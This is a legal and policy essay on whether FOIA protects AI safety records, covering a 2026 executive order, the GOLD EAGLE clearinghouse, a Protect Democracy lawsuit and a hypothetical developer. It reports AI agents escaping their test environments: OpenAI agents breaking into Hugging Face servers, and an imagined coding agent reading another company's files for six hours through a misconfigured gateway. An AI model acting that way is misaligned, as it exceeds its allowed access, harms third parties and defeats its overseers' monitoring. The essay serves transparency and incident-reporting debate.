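President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments sixty days to design a voluntary framework. Under section 3(b), a developer would be able to:

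- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government select those trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified process that measures their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the framework. Because a 1959 statute allows the NSA to withhold information about its own activities, a safety report in the NSA's files may be much harder to obtain under FOIA than the same report in CAISI's.

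Under Section 3(b), the government's access to models will be subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The clause on selecting trusted partners does not mention confidentiality, however, and the order says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company therefore needs a firmer assurance in the framework or in a separate agreement.

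The White House finished its AI framework around the start of August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August it held meetings with selected companies, and those that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework should spell out the confidentiality terms. If it does, the assurance of privacy that a court might require for Exemption 4 is in an unpublished document.

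Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and that officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. The framework reportedly leaves out open-source models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether foreign governments could qualify.

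In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the administration to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements and structure. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some portions. The request is modest, because a company can't sensibly decide whether to join a voluntary scheme without knowing the terms, and the firms that missed the August meetings did not know them.

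### The export-control directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the directive relied on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The government then allowed only organisations it had designated as trusted partners to access Mythos 5, and did not name them or explain how it chose them. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

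By 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to government-vetted partners. No agency published an order requiring it to do so.

Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But a legal commentary on Mondaq suggested that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June directive made this concern more concrete, since a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its two models in an afternoon had an obvious reason to cooperate.

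Courts would probably still treat what developers submit under the framework as voluntary. Under the airbag ruling, fear of what an agency might do next does not make a submission mandatory. The directive restricted access to models, which is different from requiring a company to hand over test results. But whether a submission is voluntary has mattered little to its confidentiality since 2019.

The pressure could matter more when an agency has to show foreseeable harm. An agency might argue that companies would stop sharing records if it released them. That prediction is less believable if the companies think they could lose permission to sell their products by refusing to share, and a requester could cite the events of June as evidence.

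### GOLD EAGLE and the cyber-sharing statute

Executive Order 14409 also directed the Treasury, in consultation with other departments, to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, verify them and organise repairs. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun receiving reports of vulnerabilities from a range of industries. The announcement did not identify the participating companies, the terms of their participation or the programme's legal basis. Participants presumably submit mainly reports of flaws in software, much of it made by other companies, and much less information about how their own AI models behave.

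Such reports have clearer protection than most volunteered information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and each other by shielding them from some lawsuits over the sharing. Indicators include information needed to identify a security vulnerability. When a company shares an indicator with the government under the Act, agencies must withhold it from FOIA requesters, which makes the Act an Exemption 3 statute. The company does not have to prove that the information is commercial or customarily kept private, and the agency does not have to foresee harm to withhold it.

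A senior official said at the launch of GOLD EAGLE that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without this law, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The Act does not mention AI, and commentators have asked whether Congress should extend it to cover AI-assisted sharing. The existing definition seems sufficient for most of what the clearinghouse handles, since a flaw found by an AI model is still a security vulnerability.

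As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but only until 11 December. Congress enacted it for ten years in 2015 and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Lawmakers then renewed it for short periods, the last of which was to end on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending bill extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The President signed that bill on 2 September, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

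The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations had urged congressional leaders to keep that provision, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. In early December negotiators were still discussing another stopgap of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*.

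If the Act expired, its sunset clause would preserve the protections for information companies had already shared. A company with a new vulnerability to report would have to rely on Exemption 4 or keep the report to itself.

### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project is a non-profit whose stated mission is to stop American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. On 7 August 2026 it sent almost identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The first two are in the Executive Office of the President, but the group maintains that both are agencies subject to FOIA. ONCD had proposed its own FOIA regulations in March.

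Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of records. For the framework, the group asked for the complete text, records identifying the companies that had joined, been invited or been considered, and records identifying the legal authority. For GOLD EAGLE, it asked for the terms of participation and the equivalent records on companies and legal authority. It did not ask for test results, the classified benchmarks or anything about how a model works internally.

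The group also asked the agencies to expedite the request. FOIA allows this when an organisation whose main activity is informing the public shows an urgent need to inform it about government activity. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than twenty days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to expedite and appealed. The bureau and the Treasury did not answer within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite. The science office said the group had delivered the request the wrong way, so the group resent it on 25 August.

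Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal trial court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order would require the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by the end of the month, to release every non-exempt record with a Vaughn index of the rest (Protect Democracy, 2026).

The group mainly argued that the records would soon lose their value, because Congress had to decide whether to renew the cyber-sharing Act and developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months under rules that outsiders couldn't examine. It also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks, but nobody outside the framework could tell whether the government's review tested for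 this kind of failure.

Judges in Washington have set deadlines like this before. The group cited orders that made agencies release records about the census before it closed, and records about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on it.

Timing weakened part of the group's case. Agencies have twenty working days to decide a request, and for three of the four defendants that period ran until 4 September, so the suit was early as a demand for the records themselves. The challenge to the agencies' failure to expedite was on time, because a requester can bring that claim sooner. The stopgap law also removed the most pressing deadline a day after the group filed. The group had anticipated this in its complaint, arguing that 11 December would then become the date that mattered.

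The legal argument stemmed from a concern about favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accepted that the government should rigorously test advanced models, but objected that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them first, without oversight from Congress or the public. The requests also cited reporting on companies' political donations to the President, but offered no evidence that donations had affected any decision about a model. The group argued that nobody could check this while the criteria and the names were secret.

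An unnamed White House official gave Axios the administration's position in August. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This may be right about what an agency must publish on its own initiative, but it does not justify refusing a FOIA request.

The two sides came to an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

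1. the text of the framework
2. records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE
3. documents identifying the trusted partners
4. records identifying the legal authority for both programmes

### The refusal of 30 October

On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four defendants that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The government also said it could not reasonably separate any part of the records for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published on a website that covers AI disputes, describes the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index.

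| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages are all emails except for one Commerce Department letter. They identify the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government says Exemption 4 applies because it derived the partners' identities from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national-security purposes. It cited the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both programmes. The index lists no record described as terms for GOLD EAGLE.

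### The Exemption 4 claim

The government wrote the 28 messages, but that alone does not defeat the claim, since the names in them may have come from the labs. The harder question is what "derived from" means. If a lab sent in a list of forty customers and officials approved twelve, the choice of those twelve is the government's own information, but publishing their names would also reveal part of the lab's customer list. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Boeing 737 MAX documents favours the government here, since the court asked whether release would expose what the company had provided. The claim would fail for any partner that officials had proposed themselves, unless naming it would reveal something else a lab had supplied.

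The names are probably commercial, although the D.C. Circuit left that question open in the execution-drug case. A list of organisations with early access to a product resembles a customer list, which courts have long treated as commercial. The government's argument would be weaker if some partners were public bodies that received access for defensive work and were not buying anything.

Confidentiality depends on facts that only the labs can supply. A lab would have to show that it keeps these customer relationships private, but software companies often advertise their best-known customers. If a lab had already named a bank or hospital chain as a user of its models, that name could lose protection, as the names on the industry group's home page did in the Tennessee Valley Authority case. It would also matter whether each lab received only its own customers' names, because a lab that let the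 government send its list to competitors would have difficulty arguing that the list was closely held.

If a court decided that an assurance of privacy was necessary, the government would also need to identify one. Section 3(b) doesn't clearly provide it, because the confidentiality wording applies to access to models. The framework might, but the government is withholding it. The first message is also dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was complete, so at least some labs must have sent their lists under an earlier understanding.

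To show foreseeable harm, the government could argue that disclosure would tell a rival whom to approach for business. The Sixth Circuit accepted a similar argument about the law firm's client lists in the same case. Officials may worry more that hackers would target an organisation known to have a powerful unreleased model. That concern is serious, but it belongs under the national-security exemption because it has little to do with the labs' commercial interests.

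Exemption 4 looks plausible as a basis for withholding names that a lab took from its own private list, but less plausible for withholding all 46 pages in full. The messages presumably contain more than names. Dates, conditions of access and the government's reasons for clearing a partner would not become a lab's information just because they appear on the same page as a customer's name.

### The other exemptions

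The court may not need to rule on Exemption 4, because the government needs only one valid exemption for each piece of information. The letter also cites Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and asserts that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A judge may well defer to that prediction. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and the White House official described the framework as unclassified after it was complete. If someone classified it later, the government would have to show that they followed the stricter procedure for classifying a record after a FOIA request has arrived. It would also have to explain why it showed classified material to companies, whose staff would normally need security clearances to see it.

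The government's Exemption 3 claim, which relies on the 2015 cyber-sharing Act, seems to be its weakest. The Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures shared with the government. A list of organisations with early access to a model is neither, and a framework that the government wrote for companies was not shared with the government. Individual passages might qualify if they described a particular vulnerability.

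Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order well. Officials wrote it nine days before the President signed the final version, and according to the index, it includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts protect drafts and legal advice so that officials can discuss a decision freely before making it. The framework, by contrast, is the finished product of those discussions, and officials went through it with outside companies four days after the date on its cover, so it is hard to describe as an internal memorandum.

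Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims when it published its account on 6 November. A judge who doubted them could order a more detailed index or sworn statements from the labs. Only sixty pages are in dispute, so the judge could also easily read them in private.

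## Applying the test to AI safety data

A ruling on the 28 withheld messages in the Protect Democracy case would mostly concern customers' names. The test is harder to apply to technical safety records, but an invented example can show how it would probably work.

### A hypothetical request for four records

Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer. It lets a federal agency in Washington test its next model before release, although no law requires this. The agency signs a letter promising to keep what Larkfield supplies under the agreement confidential, as far as the law allows. Larkfield gives the agency three records:

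- a 14-page incident report about a coding agent that found a badly configured network gateway during a test, left its test environment and read files on another company's server for six hours; it describes the flaw, the agent's steps and Larkfield's alert rules, and mentions that an engineer dismissed two alerts
- 60 pages of results from tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, including the test questions
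- a list of 25 customers with early access, which an employee emailed a week before the agency signed its letter

The agency then runs its own tests and writes a 30-page evaluation, which repeats some of Larkfield's figures.

Larkfield later releases the model with a public safety document, called a system card, that gives the overall score on each dangerous-capability test. Larkfield also publishes a two-page account of the escape and names six of the customers on its website. A journalist requests all four records and sues in Washington when the agency withholds them.

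Most of the incident report is commercial because it describes how a product behaves, even if the behaviour was bad. The dismissed alerts are less clearly commercial. Larkfield could argue that monitoring the agent is part of making the product, which is a closer connection than a tired technician has to a factory's output. The whole report came from Larkfield, and the agency's letter assured it of confidentiality. Larkfield has publicly disclosed that the agent escaped, but not the gateway settings or the alert rules. Under Judge Edwards's airbag ruling, the full report can stay private if it is sufficiently more detailed than the public account.

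Foreseeable harm is the weakest part of the case for withholding the report. A rival could copy the alert rules, and judges accepted that sort of harm in the cases about Sarepta's drug studies and Tyson's beef. But a rival would gain nothing from learning that an engineer dismissed two alerts. Publishing that passage would embarrass Larkfield, might drive away customers and might make the company less willing to report the next escape. Courts have not settled whether any of these effects counts as foreseeable harm. A judge could reasonably protect the alert rules and order the agency to release the passage about the engineer with the engineer's name removed.

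The test results are plainly commercial. The weakest part of the case for withholding them is customary privacy, because the overall scores are already public in the system card and the agency must release those. Larkfield can still protect the questions and detailed answers if a witness swears that it restricts access to them. It can easily explain the harm from disclosure, since later models may learn the answers in training once the questions are public, and Larkfield would then have to pay for a new test. The questions might also help someone build a weapon. That danger is more serious, but it isn't harm to a commercial interest, so the agency would need another exemption to withhold the questions on that ground.

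The customer list is the easiest record to withhold, apart from the six names on the website. The names are probably commercial, as customer lists usually are, and a rival would learn from them whom to approach. The weakest element is the assurance of confidentiality, because the employee sent the list before the agency had promised anything. But most Washington judges would not require a promise, and the agency never told Larkfield that it would publish the list.

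The main question about the agency's evaluation is whether the agency obtained the information from a person. The New York court's 1969 ruling on hearing aids treats an agency's test data as its own, while the Ninth Circuit's 2004 ruling on raisins supports the opposite view. Larkfield could also argue that the agency was able to test an unreleased model only because Larkfield allowed it. But Larkfield provided access rather than information, and the model's answers did not exist until the agency's staff asked their questions. Unless another exemption or the research-agreement statute applied, the agency would probably have to release most of the evaluation, except for passages that reveal Larkfield's unpublished figures.

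| Record | Commercial | Obtained from a person | Customarily private | Assurance | Foreseeable harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Mostly; the dismissed alerts are arguable | Yes | Yes, beyond the published account | Yes | Weakest element: clear for the alert rules, doubtful for the dismissed alerts | Partial release |
| Test results | Yes | Yes | Weakest element: overall scores are public | Yes | Yes, for questions and detailed answers | Release of published scores only |
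| Customer list | Probably | Yes | Yes, for 19 of 25 names | Weakest element: sent before the letter | Yes | Release of six names |
| Agency evaluation | Yes | Weakest element: the agency produced most of it | Only Larkfield's unpublished figures | Only for what Larkfield supplied | Only if release would reveal those figures | Release of most of it |

### The same request in 1993 and 2019

In 1993, Larkfield's three records would have counted as voluntary because the agency had no power to demand them. The agency would have had to prove only that they were commercial and that Larkfield did not customarily publish such information. Judges in Washington could also treat information as commercial because its disclosure might affect a company's fortunes, so the dismissed alerts would probably have stayed secret with the rest of the incident report. The published scores and the six names would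 have been released then too. The evaluation would have raised much the same problem as it does now.

By the end of 2019, the Supreme Court had held that information from any submitter must customarily be kept private to qualify for Exemption 4, but it left open whether the submitter also needs the government's assurance of privacy. That open question would have made protection of the emailed customer list slightly less certain than in 1993. The agency also had to foresee harm from disclosure, but judges differed on what this required. Judge Alsup in San Francisco would have accepted the loss of secrecy as sufficient harm, while Judge Howell in Washington, whose court the journalist could have chosen, would have wanted an explanation of how releasing the specific information would cause harm.

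Since then, Judge Pillard's 2023 ruling in *CREW* has stopped agencies in Washington from calling a passage commercial just because publicity would hurt the company. Judges have also begun to examine harm record by record. The agency would probably have to release a page or two of Larkfield's incident report that it could have withheld in 1993. The bigger change is that withholding the rest takes more work, because the agency now needs sworn evidence about who sees the records and what a competitor could do with them.

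### Published safety reports as evidence of custom

AI developers publish much about the dangers of their own products, and a requester can use this to challenge a claim that they customarily keep such information secret. Some of these disclosures are compulsory. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card can serve as this report.

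Developers sometimes publish much more than that. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident, explaining why its safeguards had failed and what it would change, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, outside evaluators whom OpenAI had invited to investigate, published a reconstruction based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

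If OpenAI gave an agency a confidential report on another escape, a requester would argue that the company customarily publishes such reports. One published report is weak evidence of a custom, especially when it followed an attack on another company's servers that would have been hard to keep quiet. Publishing an analysis of transcripts also does not show that the company customarily publishes the transcripts. But if OpenAI published similar reports after its next three incidents, a judge would have good reason to doubt a sworn statement that it keeps such reports private.

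The airbag case gives some idea of which AI safety data a court might treat as confidential. A system card that lists a model's scores on named tests is closer to General Motors' chart of materials by model than to Toyota's general information about one generic vehicle. A developer that publishes such a card would therefore struggle to claim that it customarily keeps overall scores secret. It could more easily make that claim about a test's questions, transcripts and failed versions.

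Whether Exemption 4 applies can also depend on timing. A developer that always publishes its scores at launch still keeps them private until then, and a court could protect them during that period. The exemption claim would fail once the system card came out, so a slow agency might begin processing a request while the scores are secret and finish after they are public.

Edwards's approach considers only the submitter's own practice, so OpenAI's openness should matter little for Larkfield. If a court accepted the Labor Department's view that other companies' practice is relevant, a competitor's publications could be used against a secretive developer.

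Under a test based on custom, each detailed report a company chooses to release slightly weakens its next claim of secrecy, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to release less. SB 53 limits how far a large developer can follow that advice. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions where those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Those explanations, written before anyone filed a FOIA request, would be good evidence that the developer deliberately kept the redacted passages private.

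### Embarrassment and pressure

Suppose two of Larkfield's customers would cancel their contracts if they read that an engineer had dismissed the alerts. Larkfield would lose money, which could satisfy the wording of Judge Chin's test, "commercial or financial harm", but probably should not be enough. The customers would leave because they had learned a true fact about the company's safety practices. If such losses counted, agencies would have a stronger case for keeping worse failures secret. The D.C. Circuit has twice refused to treat bad publicity as something Exemption 4 protects against, although neither ruling interpreted the 2016 harm requirement.

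Larkfield would have a stronger argument based on security if the flaw is still open. If the incident report showed hackers how to get through the gateway, a break-in could cost Larkfield money whatever the public thought of the company. That argument becomes much weaker once Larkfield repairs the gateway. The alert rules might remain useful to an attacker for longer, since a company can't replace its whole monitoring system after every incident.

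Larkfield may also have cooperated because it feared restrictions like those the government placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. That motive would not affect whether its records are confidential, but a judge who accepts lost cooperation as a harm should ask whether Larkfield could stop sharing without risking such restrictions.

If Congress made reporting compulsory, the argument that disclosure would discourage companies from cooperating would carry almost no weight. A company could include less detail, but the law would still require it to report. To keep the report secret, the company would have to show that disclosure would cause commercial harm or rely on a secrecy clause in the reporting law.

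### Reporting laws with their own secrecy clauses

SB 53 contains such a clause, and so do several bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026. One is Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* would create a broader system of audits and reports, and Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would set up a voluntary channel for incident reports at NIST.

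| Law or bill | Incident reports | Secrecy clause | What it would make available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Compulsory, within 15 days | Exempts incident reports and internal-use risk assessments from California's records law | Developers' published reports; a yearly anonymised summary for the Legislature and Governor |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Compulsory, within 7 days | Exemption 3, plus state and local records laws | No public summary |
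| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory, within 72 hours | A FOIA clause for independent assessments but none for incident reports | Redacted audits and assessments; a yearly anonymised report to Congress and the President |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Voluntary | Exemption 3, plus state and local records laws | A public database with anonymised entries |

California's clause lets the state withhold any report of a critical safety incident under the Act, regardless of whether the report is commercial or the company publishes similar ones. The Legislature's stated reason also differs from the purpose of Exemption 4. The Legislature found that these reports could contain information that might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and did not mention competition.

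But SB 53 covers few incidents. An agent's escape counts as loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Larkfield's agent neither hurt nor deceived anyone, so Larkfield would probably not have to report the escape. If Larkfield reported it anyway, the clause might not apply, because it protects reports of critical safety incidents. A company could therefore get less protection under this clause for a voluntary report than for a required one.

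California may also share incident reports with the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The state's clause exempts the reports only from its own records law, and FOIA's Exemption 3 recognises only federal statutes. A journalist could therefore request the same report from the federal agency under FOIA. Exemption 4 might still cover it, since a state can be a "person" and the company remains the original source. But the company would have to prove again that it keeps the information private and that disclosure would cause harm, and it might not know that California had shared the report.

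The AI Incident Reporting Act would protect Larkfield's incident report much more securely. Reportable activity includes behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. It excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but Larkfield's agent was taking a coding test that had no such purpose. Some of the dangerous-capability results might also be reportable, because the bill covers capabilities that could materially help someone make a biological weapon. The bill's protection would not cover the agency's own evaluation, since it applies to information that companies submit.

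Besides keeping reports secret, Moran's bill would give developers protections that Exemption 4 does not. It would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer, and would stop governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act to prevent a danger to the public or to national security, and could prove a violation from independent evidence. The public would get very little in return, because the only people the bill requires the Commerce Department to inform are congressional leaders.

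Obernolte's bill exempts from FOIA the assessments that independent organisations would make of the largest developers, but it does not exempt incident reports. Those reports go through a channel the bill calls confidential, and only officials with a specific need may read them, but that restriction is not a FOIA exemption. Larkfield would have to report its agent's escape if a court or regulator treated it as "loss of control", which in this bill requires no injury. Larkfield would then depend on Exemption 4 to keep the report from being disclosed, and since reporting would be compulsory, it could hardly claim that disclosure would end its cooperation.

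The gap also affects the FRONTIER Act's public reports. A developer could redact a report before publishing it but would have to send the Commerce Department the full version. The FOIA clause does not mention those unredacted copies, so only Exemption 4 and the other general exemptions would protect the redacted passages from disclosure. State attorneys general could also choose to receive incident reports, and the bill does not override their states' records laws.

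Even the clause on assessments in Obernolte's bill could be better drafted. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new Exemption 3 statute to cite the paragraph that contains that exemption. Moran's and Warner's bills do this, but Obernolte's cites only section 552 as a whole. A court might enforce the clause anyway because its wording is clear, but a short amendment would prevent a dispute over the citation.

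Warner's clause comes closest to fixing the weakness in the Larkfield example. It would protect "any information" shared through the voluntary channel, including the dismissed alerts, and the anonymised database would let others learn from the incident. It would also protect reports from researchers and civil society groups. But the channel is for incidents, so a company could not safely use it for a customer list or routine test results. Warner would separately require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations.

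All three federal proposals are still bills. PolicyRisk's page *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists Moran's bill only as introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought it could become part of a package ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

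A narrower proposal concerns the Defense Department's own AI systems. A House subcommittee wanted the annual defence bill to create an incident-reporting programme with protected disclosures, but left many details vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert on the law firm Wiley's website.

### Whether fear of disclosure discourages reporting

Many proposals for AI incident reporting assume that companies will say more if the law guarantees confidentiality. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that a reporting system set up by statute could strictly guarantee confidentiality. It noted that existing databases without legal protection mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered. The think tank FAS proposed a voluntary federal hub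 modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots confidentially report mistakes and near misses.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, wrote in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that he once used that system after flying into restricted airspace. He believed he had permission because another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message. NASA, which runs the system and has no power to punish pilots, protected his identity, and his prompt report gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation.

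This example supports confidentiality, but it is weak evidence about FOIA. A pilot who reports an error has more reason to fear losing a licence than a journalist's request for records, and Exemption 4 does not prevent punishment. If AI companies don't report because they fear enforcement, Moran's limits on how officials may use a report would matter more than his secrecy clause. A commenter on CircleID's article doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course even if the pilot doesn't tell them, while the public learned about some AI incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

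So far, FOIA does not seem to have stopped all sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to their models, when no statute clearly exempted everything they would send. They may still have held back their frankest documents. The best direct evidence that companies hold back without a promise of secrecy is the Lockheed employee's sworn statement that her company gave more detail after officials made one. An AI developer could offer a judge a similar comparison if it kept records of what it sent before and after such a promise.

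Compulsory reporting is one answer to companies' reluctance. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended requiring reports of certain incidents and encouraging voluntary reports of others. This would fit the limits of Exemption 4 fairly well, because the government would not need to promise secrecy to get reports of serious failures, and a statute could reserve its strongest protection for near misses that companies are not required to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the reporter's anonymity as separate design choices, so a law can compel a report and still conceal who made it.

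The case for public access is strongest when other people need the information to prevent the same failure. Protect Democracy argued that the detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident let researchers study a demonstrated failure while companies were still working on remedies. Accascina argued that developers outside a closed reporting network would keep repeating mistakes that its members already understood. He proposed keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the company could review.

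His proposal seems better than leaving the public to rely on FOIA requests, because an agency could publish the useful lesson soon after the repair, while a requester may wait months for a redacted report. But an agency that chooses which lessons to publish can leave out its own mistakes, so FOIA is still necessary for checking the agency. The agency's evaluation is the most useful record for that purpose, and in the Larkfield example it is also the record that Exemption 4 protects least.

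### What a company and an agency can settle in advance

Larkfield could have avoided several of its problems before sending anything. The agency's letter should have come first and covered earlier emails, telephone notes and anything the agency learned by testing the model. The letter would not have turned the agency's findings into Larkfield's information, but it would have removed the doubt about the customer list. Larkfield could also have replaced the customers' names with code numbers if the agency did not need to know who they were.

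The incident report would have been easier to defend as two documents. One would contain the gateway settings and alert rules, with a short sworn statement of what a competitor or attacker could do with them. The other would describe what the staff did. Larkfield could let officials read the second document at its own office without giving them a copy, since FOIA generally covers only records that an agency has obtained and controls. But this would harm safety, because officials cannot easily compare incidents at different companies from memory.

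A separate statute may cover part of the report. The gateway flaw is a security vulnerability, so Larkfield could share the passage describing it under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 while the Act remains in force. The account of the engineer's decision would probably need different protection.

When Larkfield prepares its system card, it should record which results it is leaving out and who may see them. If it later publishes some of those results, it should tell the agency, because publication can make an earlier sworn statement false. It should also be careful about promising to publish full reports of all future incidents. Boeing kept its Exemption 4 protection despite a general promise of openness, but a specific commitment to publish a particular type of report would be riskier.

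An agency that wants to disclose more can say so before it accepts a document. It could tell every developer that it will publish its own evaluations and a summary of each incident. Courts have generally held that such notices defeat a later claim of confidentiality. The notice should be specific, because a vague reference to FOIA could frighten companies without telling them what will become public.

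A time limit on confidentiality would often suit both the agency and the developer. The agency might promise to keep a flaw secret until 90 days after the repair and then publish a summary of the incident. It might also promise to keep unpublished test questions confidential for as long as Larkfield still uses them and the law allows. Some developers would refuse those terms and send nothing. A developer that accepted them would know, before it sent the incident report, which parts would eventually become public.
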